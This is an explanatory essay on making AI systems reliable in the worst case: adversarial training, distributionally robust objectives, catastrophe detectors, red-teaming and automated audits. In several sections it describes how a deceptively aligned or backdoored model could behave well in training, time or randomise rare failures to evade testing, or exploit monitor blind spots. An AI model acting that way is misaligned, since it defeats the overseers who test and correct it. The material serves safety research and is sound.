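# Guaranteeing that an AI system does only what it was trained to do: worst-case training and proofs that bad behaviour is absent

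## Why is training a system to do X not enough to make it do only X?

Developers build most modern AI systems by machine learning. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They run it on many examples and adjust the weights a little at a time so that its outputs score better. The resulting system does the intended task well on inputs that resemble those examples. Ensuring that it never does something terrible on an input nobody tried is a separate, harder problem. It matters more as systems gain power over the world. A chatbot that produces nonsense once in a million conversations is a nuisance, but a system running a power grid may do serious harm the first time it fails.

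The job therefore has two steps. Write M for the model, x for an input and M(x) for the output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research agenda from a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the example of an engineering assistant: x is a description of a project and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. Let C be a catastrophe detector, meaning a person, program or second model that judges whether an output amounts to a catastrophe. Then:

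1. Train M to do X on the training distribution, that is, on inputs drawn with the frequencies they have in training.
2. Ensure that C(M(x)) is false for every input x that M may meet.

Developers can sometimes run C on every output and block the bad ones. But a good detector may involve a team of people or many runs of another model, and a system that acts in seconds cannot wait for them. The Alignment Research Center adds that blocking an output can itself be catastrophic if the situation is urgent and there is no safe fallback. So the usual assumption is that C is available during M's training but unavailable, or too expensive, once M is in use.

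### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is a system's expected performance over a given distribution of inputs. Worst-case performance is its performance on the input it handles worst within a stated set. Ordinary training improves the average case. A medical chatbot might answer well except on one question in a million, where it recommends a lethal dose. Its average performance would be excellent, but its worst answer could kill someone. Training may never fix this, because 100,000 questions drawn at random have about a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, which leaves training with no error to correct.

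One possible remedy is to penalize dangerous outputs heavily in the training score. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* says that any safe system will probably include something like this, but that it guarantees only that the model behaves acceptably on average, and only while the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training inputs.

The inputs a system meets in use usually differ from those it met in training. This difference is called distribution shift, and an example is a driving system trained on dry roads that meets snow. Some shift is unavoidable. A model trained on web text up to a certain day will do all its work after that day, and it can use the date alone to distinguish training from use.

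A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain string of characters. Hubinger repeats an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which the trigger is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A tester cannot produce that input without factoring the number, but somebody may well publish the factors one day, and a model reading the news would then come across them.

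In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A deceptively aligned engineering assistant would avoid suggesting a doomsday device during training, then look for a chance to suggest one when people would build it. In such a case, good behaviour in training is no evidence of how the model will behave later, because a well-meaning model would behave the same way in training.

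### What counts as a catastrophe

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center uses nearly the same definition but sets a higher threshold. It calls a car hitting a pedestrian undesirable and the destruction of all life on Earth a catastrophe. The definition doesn't specify the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

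Christiano says a judge should mark an episode as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and what it observed was plausible enough that we could expect it to cope. He also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic episode, whatever happens in the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this assumption is stronger than it looks. If the judge looks only at outcomes and anything can happen in the world, then some possible world produces a disaster however the system acts, and no policy is safe. The judge therefore has to assess the decision, and presumably whether the harm was foreseeable. This limits Step 2 to ensuring, at best, that the system never knowingly or recklessly causes a disaster, which is a much narrower goal than ensuring that no disaster happens.

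The judge can be a human when the system is weak. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained.

### Why testing falls short

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the model passes all n tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

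A million clean tests sounds like a lot. It puts the failure rate below three in a million, and a service that handles a billion requests could still fail 3,000 times. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in a billion uses, the testers would need three billion clean tests. All of this also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the uses. If they don't, the bound says nothing about the inputs that matter. (Later methods try to estimate failure rates too low for any test to reveal.)

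Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If we start with no opinion about the model's reliability, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then observe n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). With a million steps in training and a billion in use, that is 99.9%. This figure is not a forecast, because the starting assumption is very pessimistic. It treats a model that fails half the time as just as likely as one that almost never fails. But the formula still shows how the risk depends on the amount of use relative to training. Getting the chance down to 1% takes a clean record about 99 times as long as the period of use, and commercial systems get far more use than testing.

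Testing is even less reliable if the model can control how often it fails. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ziegler, who led a team on adversarial training at the research group Redwood Research, describes two ways for a deceptive model to get through training. It can wait for a striking change that shows training is over. Or, if it can't tell training from use, it can misbehave at random, and so rarely that the first failure probably comes after release. Under Hubinger's model, the best rate for such a system is about seven failures per billion inputs if it faces a million tests and a billion uses. At that rate, there is a 99.3% chance that the tests find no failure, and at least one failure in use is nearly certain. It is doubtful that a real network could hold to so low a rate, but a tester couldn't rule it out by running more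 of the same tests.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay that discusses self-driving cars among other cases, argues that fixing failures as they turn up will not bring the failure rate to zero. A space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, so there are exponentially many corner cases, each rare and different in kind from the others, and fixing one does not fix the rest. The argument depends on that last claim, which is empirical, and neural networks do sometimes generalise from a few corrections. It still shows that nobody can assume a fix will generalise.

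### Low stakes and high stakes

Failures that testing misses are tolerable in some settings. Christiano uses this to divide the alignment problem into two parts. The first is finding a good objective, so that training rewards what people actually want. The second is robustness, which means making sure the system never fails badly, even once.

He isolates the first part by assuming that the stakes are low, meaning that no handful of decisions matters much and only average behaviour counts, over periods far longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain. Distribution shift is then no longer a serious threat, because if the inputs change, the system does poorly only until the developers retrain it on the new inputs, and the total loss is small.

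The formal version of the low-stakes goal shows why it is not enough when stakes are high. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions that pass before new data reaches the model, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The bound on the average shortfall per decision then scales as ρk/√T, so making four times as many decisions halves it. Christiano can prove such a bound only for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck, and he relies on informal arguments to extend it to neural networks. If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound does not rule out that loss.

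A system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. If its objective is wrong, things can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that no human understands. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, gives the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. The board wants to reward decisions that are good for long-run profit but cannot tell which ones those are, so things could go badly without any single disastrous decision.

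*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, defines high-stakes settings as those in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Deceptive alignment is mostly a high-stakes problem. Ziegler thinks a perfect training signal would not prevent it, since a model could score perfectly throughout training and fail afterwards, though he grants that a poor signal makes deceptive alignment easier.

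### Malign and benign failures

Eliminating every kind of failure on every input looks hopeless, and Christiano does not ask for it. He distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system doesn't know what to do in a new situation and performs badly, like a delivery robot that spins in circles in thick fog. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal, like the engineering assistant that secretly designs something for a purpose of its own.

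He thinks removing benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Like human incompetence, these failures can be deadly where the stakes are already high, but they don't push the world in any consistent direction. Malign failures consistently push it toward whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong, and they threaten humanity even if no other dangerous technology is around.

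Christiano also expects malign failures to be easier to prevent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, makes a part of the network capable only if that part does something during training. A malign failure requires capable parts, so it has to use ones that were active in training but behave differently under other conditions. Someone who could read the network might find those parts. The guarantee can also allow benign mistakes and refusals to act, so the system can keep a wide margin around anything irreversible.

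Christiano admits that the boundary is blurry. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches over every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is purely a matter of incompetence, but it leads the search to a strategy that works against the person. Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible systems, which help people oversee and correct them, will make the boundary clearer, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

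### Is a worst-case guarantee necessary?

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris tries to distinguish the different reasons people often have for insisting on worst-case reasoning. The most important is that something may be optimising against you. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten smart people check them for traps, it will look for a trap they miss. The danger remains even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating, because the system is searching for that share.

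Shlegeris thinks researchers, himself included, have applied this reason too broadly. A misaligned model may work against its developers, but the training procedure doesn't. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. So the risk in training depends on how common misaligned models are, not just on whether they can exist. By contrast, blocking some of the strategies of a misaligned model that is already running achieves very little if others remain.

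Other reasons to consider the worst case don't depend on an adversary. Harm may be irreversible, leaving no later chance to learn from it. Ziegler worries that a very intelligent system with any real influence could cause such harm in a handful of actions. There are also many ways to fail. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labelling the training data, but he can imagine about a hundred equally plausible scenarios, and a good outcome may require avoiding all of them. Finally, some researchers assume the worst for convenience, as cryptographers do when they suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a solution for the hard case also covers the easier ones. This last reason justifies studying the worst case but isn't evidence that it will occur.

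Shah raised the main objection in his comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that a corrigible agent, even one of modest ability, would avoid catastrophes in practice because it wants to help and would know that people don't want them. Developers could therefore settle for corrigibility if a separate guarantee turned out to be impossible or too expensive. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, answered that developers may need worst-case training to get a corrigible agent. Without it, they could end up with an agent that looks corrigible on the training distribution but does something malign after release. Shah accepted this.

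He was right to, though the reply answers only part of the objection. A system that tried to help on every input would need no further guarantee against malign failures. But it is hard to tell whether a system does this, and good behaviour on the training distribution cannot settle the question, for the reasons above.

In 2018 Christiano listed three families of technique that might guarantee that a system does only what it was trained to do. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which the model fails catastrophically and training on them. It is a practical substitute for an exhaustive search, which would take exponential time. Verification means looking for a mathematical proof that no such input exists. Transparency means looking inside the model to work out under what conditions it would turn malign.

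## How can training optimise the worst case instead of the average?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model did on one case. This average can be low even if the model fails disastrously in rare cases, so researchers have proposed several alternatives to it.

Write L(x) for the model's loss on case x, and P for the training distribution. The main candidates are:

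- Expected loss, E_P[L], which is the mean loss over cases drawn from P. Ordinary training minimises this.
- Maximum loss, which is the largest L(x) over all x in a stated set. Choosing weights to make it as small as possible is a minimax problem, because it minimises a maximum.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.01, it is the mean over the worst 1%.
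- Worst expected loss, which is the largest E_Q[L] over all distributions Q in a set U of distributions near P. Minimising it is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

Computing CVaR seems to require sorting all the cases by loss, but there is a more convenient formula. With α as the worst fraction, the version in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) becomes:

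CVaR_α = the minimum over t of { t + E_P[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

At the best value of t, a fraction α of the cases have losses above t (ignoring ties). The second term is then the average amount by which those losses exceed t, so adding t gives their mean. Training can adjust t along with the weights.

### CVaR is a worst case over distributions

CVaR is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It equals the mean when α = 1 and the maximum when α is small enough to cover a single case. It is also a form of DRO.

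The average loss over the worst 1% of cases, called CVaR at α = 0.01, is also the highest expected loss an opponent can cause by making cases up to 100 times likelier. With N equally likely cases, the opponent can raise each probability from 1/N to at most 100/N, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. The opponent does the most damage by giving 100/N to the worst case, then to the second worst, and so on, until the total reaches 1 after N/100 cases. The expected loss is then the plain average over those cases, which are the worst 1%.

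The same argument works for any α and for cases that are not equally likely. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the general rule that the opponent can choose any probabilities q_i up to p_i/α. So minimising the mean loss on the worst 1% of cases also protects against every distribution shift that makes no case more than 100 times as likely.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery van may face 10,000 equally likely situations. Policy A crashes in one of them, for a loss of 1,000, and arrives on time in all the others, for a loss of 0. Policy B drives a little slower and has a loss of 0.2 in every situation.

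| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Maximum loss | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The worst 1% is 100 situations, so A's average over them is 1,000/100 = 10. A developer who minimises the mean picks A, and one who minimises either of the other two measures picks B.

If the bad situation has probability p, A's expected loss is 1,000p, which exceeds B's 0.2 when p is above 2 in 10,000. A is therefore the worse choice if its bad situation is more than twice as likely as the developer thought. CVaR gives the same answer. Averaging over only the worst half of the situations doubles the bad situation's probability to 1 in 5,000, so A's mean loss is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2, equal to B's.

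Choosing A can be rational, because it does better in the long run if the probabilities are right and a crash is 5,000 times as bad as a slight delay. B makes sense if the developer can't be sure of the probabilities or can't accept even one crash. Uncertainty about the probabilities is realistic. In 10,000 trials, A would crash once on average at the assumed rate and twice at double that rate, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

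### Which distributions count as near?

The choice of U determines what DRO protects against. A common measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q_i ln(q_i/p_i) over all cases. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A KL limit restricts the total change in the distribution, so the opponent can still make one rare case many times likelier. In the van example, a limit of 0.1 lets the opponent make A's bad situation about 225 times likelier, which raises A's expected loss to about 22.5.

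CVaR and KL limits both only reweight cases, so a case with probability zero under P still has probability zero afterwards. In practice, P is usually a finite list of training examples, and any input missing from the list gets no weight. If the van's developers trained on 1,000 situations drawn at random, the sample would probably not include the crash, and every objective in the table would then give A a loss of zero.

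The Wasserstein distance, a different measure of nearness, partly fixes this. It is based on how far probability has to move from one input to another, so the opponent can alter inputs slightly as well as reweight them. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) uses it to turn DRO into a training procedure that perturbs each training input in the most harmful direction, with a penalty for moving it far. This covers inputs close to the training data but may miss a failure that needs a very different input, such as a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

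### WARDEN: distributionally robust training for language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, a method that applies DRO to chatbots that users try to trick into giving harmful answers.

It builds on existing methods that attack the model during training. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. The methods shift these numbers slightly in a direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to give a safe answer anyway. This takes much less computation than searching for words that have the same effect. But the methods average the resulting losses with equal weight, so a few very effective attacks may have little effect on training when most attacks are weak.

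WARDEN keeps the attacks and changes only the averaging. For a batch of losses L_1, ..., L_B, it minimises the worst weighted average within a KL limit ε. The opponent's problem has a convenient solution, so the quantity to minimise becomes:

λε + (λ + κ) × ln( mean of exp(L_i / (λ + κ)) )

Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L_i / (λ + κ)), where L_i is its loss and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A smaller λ concentrates training more on the hardest examples. For a batch of two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the weights are about 45% and 55% when λ + κ is 10, which is close to a plain average. When λ + κ is 1, they are about 12% and 88%. One version of WARDEN learns λ gradually during training, and the other solves for the best λ at every step.

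Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, adding it to three existing training methods called CAT, CAPO and MixAT. They then attacked each model with 40 harmful requests in four ways: asking directly, using tricks written by people, and running two automated attacks. They also checked whether the models still handled 40 harmless requests. Some of the results were:

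| Model and base method | Version of λ | Attack success, before → after | Harmless-request score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | solved | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
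| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | learned | 1.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |

The reweighting usually helped, and it helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. But two of these gains came with a large drop in performance on harmless requests. The Zephyr model trained with CAPO and WARDEN passed only 19 of the 40, so part of its improvement may come from answering fewer requests of any kind.

A more cautious objective did not always make the model safer. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at an ε of about 0.1 and rose at higher values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that higher values make training overemphasise a small set of very hard examples. Holding λ fixed at 5 also did worse than CAPO without any reweighting, with an attack success rate of 53.6%.

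Even a zero in the table is far from a guarantee that the attack never works. If one kind of attack fails in all 40 attempts, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 7%, and only for requests like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

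### What caution costs

A policy chosen for its worst case may do worse everywhere else, and the over-refusal in WARDEN is one form of this problem. Policy B in the van example is another, with a mean loss twice A's. A strict minimax rule can be even more wasteful. If driving always carries some small chance of a crash, the policy with the smallest maximum loss may be to stay parked.

Experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) show similar drawbacks. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a CVaR version that, for each prompt, maximises the mean reward over the worst fraction of the model's possible responses. This discourages occasional bad answers to ordinary prompts, but it gives no extra weight to rare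 prompts, such as those that would trigger a backdoor.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) considered the harm from prompts and responses together. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used both to train a language model with 3 billion weights. The baseline limited the average harm score. Their method compares the whole spread of harm scores with that of a reference model, and the version with CVaR weights uses only the highest scores. That version gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for the baseline, and its highest harm scores were also lower. But its average harm score and helpfulness were worse.

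The same harm model that guided the training also produced the figures for safe answers, which could make both methods look safer than they are. On a separate set of harmful prompts, with another language model as judge, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

A developer can also mix the average and worst-case objectives. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers an opponent who can reduce the probability of any case by at most a fraction ε. The worst expected loss is then (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times the CVaR. In the van example, B becomes the better choice when just over 1% of the weight is on the worst-1% mean. A developer who uses a mixture still has to decide how much average performance to give up, and a small change in ε can change which option is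 better.

Another remedy is to minimise regret, the gap between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy for the same situation. If we add a situation to the van example in which a bridge collapses and every policy loses 5,000, A and B have the same maximum loss, so minimax ranks them equally. Their maximum regrets are still 999.8 and 0.2, because every policy has zero regret when the bridge collapses.

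Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with minimising worst-case regret when the reward model may be wrong. They trained a language model with half a billion weights against one reward model, then used a second, stronger reward model to measure the true quality of its answers. Standard DRO, which optimises for the worst-case rewards, improved the score by at most 0.79. PPO, a common training method with no such protection, reached 1.20, and the best version of the regret method reached 1.43. Standard DRO did badly partly because its penalty depends only on how much probability the model puts on its likeliest response, whether or not the reward model ranks that response highly. But a simpler version of the regret method reached only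 1.17, so changing the objective was not enough by itself to beat PPO.

Regret is also the wrong measure for some safety questions, because a policy can have low regret and still do terrible things if every policy it is compared with does them too.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's "Learning with catastrophes" avoids much of this caution by applying the worst case only to catastrophes. The agent should maximise its average reward but must never make a catastrophic decision, in any environment. An ordinary failure, such as a slow delivery, only lowers the average.

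The agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, τ, of everything the agent observed and did. An ordinary prediction task is a special case in which each transcript has one input and one label.

During training, the developers can show any transcript, real or invented, to the catastrophe detector C, which Christiano calls an oracle. This makes the problem solvable without disasters. For example, a driving agent can learn from an invented transcript that it must not speed up towards a pedestrian. Training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. C is unavailable during real episodes, when a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure.

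A method's performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Christiano compares the reward with that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. He assumes that such a policy exists, because otherwise the comparison would make no sense.

With unlimited use of C, any learning algorithm can be "hardened". Before each real episode:

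1. Run the agent in every possible environment and record the transcripts.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, start the real episode.

This process ends if the agent is a competent learner. In each catastrophic transcript, the agent did much worse than the safe policy would have, and a competent learner can make only a limited number of such mistakes before it matches that policy. In a toy case, the agent chooses among 1,000 policies, at least one of them safe, and every decision is a yes or a no. The agent follows the majority of the remaining policies. Whenever its decision is catastrophic, it discards every policy that agreed with it, which is at least half of those left. After at most nine mistakes, it makes only safe decisions.

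So the learning is manageable, but the search in step 1 is too large. Even if the agent observed only one bit at each step, an episode of 100 steps would have 2^100 possible observation sequences. Checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A real system observes far more than one bit at a time, and each added bit doubles the number of sequences.

### What the oracle has to judge

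Shah objects that no policy is safe if the oracle judges only outcomes. This matters for the hardening loop because step 1 searches every possible environment, including those in which the bridge collapses whatever the agent does. An oracle that looked only at the collapse would mark every transcript from those environments as catastrophic. The loop would never end, and the agent would receive −1 for every policy it tried, so it could not learn which policies were safer.

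In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shah and a reader called rmoehn discussed how the oracle, which sees both the agent's observations and its actions, would have to work in practice. They agreed that it must decide whether the agent was accountable for the disaster, and that the essay should have said so. This is much harder to judge than whether a bridge has fallen. As rmoehn pointed out, an agent required to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and guarding against disasters, at the expense of its actual task.

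Another commenter, avturchin, suggested training a fast model to predict the oracle's judgements, which the agent could carry with it and consult before acting. The agent would choose a plan only if the predictor approved both the plan and small variations on it. This would rule out fragile plans, such as steering between two pedestrians at speed. The predictor would add a useful second check, but it would itself be a trained model that could fail on rare inputs, so developers would still need to guarantee its worst-case behaviour.

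### Replacing the search with a game

Since nobody can search every environment, Christiano proposes training a second system, the adversary, to find the bad ones. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary playing the part of the environment. The adversary wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode:

1. The agent and the adversary play a game, which produces a transcript.
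2. If the transcript is catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. The count of safe games goes back to zero.
3. If it is not, the adversary trains on it with a reward of −1, and the count goes up by one.
4. Once the agent has survived a chosen number of games in a row, the real episode begins.

This is adversarial training, and the developers choose how many games are played in a row. The hope is that if a skilled adversary can't cause a catastrophe, real-world conditions can't either.

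A long run of safe games may only mean that the adversary is weak. For example, a practical adversary would not find a backdoor triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, although an exhaustive search eventually would. The adversary also has to simulate a believable environment, because an oracle that follows Christiano's rules will not count it as a failure if the agent mishandles impossible observations.

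Training two systems against each other can also be unstable. In a simple example, one player adjusts x to make the product xy small, while the other adjusts y to make it large. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players simultaneously take small steps in the direction that currently looks best, they circle this point and slowly move away from it. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as at the start.

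An agent can likewise fix each new failure by relearning an old one. Christiano's procedure offers some protection because it keeps every catastrophic transcript in the training data. It can't help with failures the adversary never finds, and a poor adversary also wastes training on cases that aren't the agent's worst. Christiano thinks the game has serious problems and doubts it can work alone, but he expects developers could combine it with other techniques.

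## Can searching for failures and training on them remove the failures?

Christiano's game between an agent and an adversary is one version of adversarial training. Researchers have tried others on simulated robots, story-writing models, Go programs and chatbots. All of them begin with a search for inputs on which the system's behaviour would count as catastrophic. The retrained system usually resists the attacks it trained on, but it is much less clear that it resists attacks nobody has tried yet.

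### Ways to find a failing input

The simplest way to search for failures is to pay a human red team, a group whose job is to make the system fail. People can invent situations unlike anything in the training data, and they can tell when they have succeeded, but they are slow. In one experiment described below, contractors took between 13 and 44 minutes on average to find a single failure.

Gradient search is faster. For an image classifier, a program calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If the total change is small enough, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, so nobody has to check the correct label. Networks trained against such attacks have kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs. The method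 is harder to apply to text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and editing one word can make a harmless sentence harmful.

Another option is a trained adversary, like the one Christiano proposed. In practice this needs an automatic judge, so it suits games. Redwood Research saw a further obstacle for language models. If the adversary and its target start from the same pretrained network, they contain roughly the same knowledge, so the target should recognise any harmful text that the adversary can learn to write. That argument seems sound to me only where the adversary needs more knowledge than its target has, and the Go results below suggest that it often doesn't.

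Testers can also train a model to predict where the system is likely to fail, and spend their effort there.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built such a predictor for two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a car round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, an agent has to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and fails if the body falls. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's whole training took.

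The predictor, f(x), is a network that estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition x. With a perfect predictor, the quickest search would run the agent again and again from the one start with the highest probability. A real predictor will be wrong in places, so the search spreads its attempts:

1. Draw many starting conditions from the usual distribution.
2. Calculate f for all of them, which costs almost nothing compared with running the agent.
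3. Run the agent from the start with the highest value.
4. If it does not fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

Training the predictor f is the hard part, because it needs many examples of failure and the finished agent hardly ever fails. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. Each record contains the start x, a description θ of the agent at that time (such as how far it was through training), and whether it failed. The network learns to predict failure from x and θ, and the tester then sets θ to describe the finished agent.

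A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how difficult the start x is and h measures how weak the agent θ is. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it gives the network 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. The network's estimate of h may be badly wrong for the finished agent, but the search only has to rank the starts, and h doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every start.

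The savings were large. These are medians over five agents in each task:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Even counting that time, guided search was 27 and 61 times faster, respectively.

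Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent, although the agent could still fall. It had learned to cope with those particular conditions but still had the underlying weakness, as also happens in the experiments below.

Finding failures faster also helps developers choose between systems. Among 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during a long random evaluation, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable. Uesato and colleagues call this an extremely naive form of adversarial training, because it selects a better agent from a list instead of changing the weights.

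This approach assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The assumption is reasonable for falling over, but much less so for a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger never appeared in training, the predictor has no recorded failures from which it could learn to look for the trigger. A model that became deceptive only late in training would pose the same problem.

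### Audits by AI agents

Language models now do some of the red team's work. In a typical automated audit, one model simulates a user, and often the files and tools around the system under test, and tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long exchange. Another model reads the transcript and scores it. Developers can run far more of these exchanges than a human team could, and can vary the situation each time.

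By 2026 such audits also served as a check on training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps some audits separate from its training data so that it can see whether a fix also works on cases other than the ones that prompted it. The results for Claude below depend on this separation.

The model that scores the transcripts is a catastrophe detector, and it can miss misbehaviour. In 2026, Anthropic researchers built SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of transcripts whose misbehaviour exploits the blind spots of leading AI monitors. An audit may therefore find no misbehaviour because there was none or because the detector missed it.

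### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task in which failures were harmless but easy for people to recognise. They used a physical injury to a story character as a stand-in for a catastrophe. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to write one more without introducing such an injury.

The system used a language model with 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on fan fiction, to propose the next sentence. A classifier with 304 million weights then scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team concentrated on the classifier, so they counted it as a failure when the classifier let through a sentence that involved an injury.

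Contractors labelled 166,210 story snippets, about a tenth of them injurious, to train a baseline classifier. When a contractor was unsure, the team counted the snippet as injurious. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but received a low score. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
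3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool, adding 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

The team then measured how long contractors took to find a failure in the baseline classifier and in the final one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

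| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work. But a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour.

Adversarial training did not change performance on ordinary stories. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a new set of 100,033, but the test was too small to reveal any improvement.

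Most of the reliability on ordinary stories came from a very strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, which eliminated more than half of the proposals. Human raters still found the remaining sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, so a rejected sentence is easy to replace. An engineering assistant might have far fewer acceptable answers to choose from, and Ziegler and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for more open-ended tasks.

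The failures that contractors found also became milder. In small samples, the worst failure against the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final classifier implied that somebody's father had died. However, when the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect how the contractors searched.

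Another encouraging result was that attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that the remaining weaknesses had been there all along, and that retraining removed others without adding many new ones.

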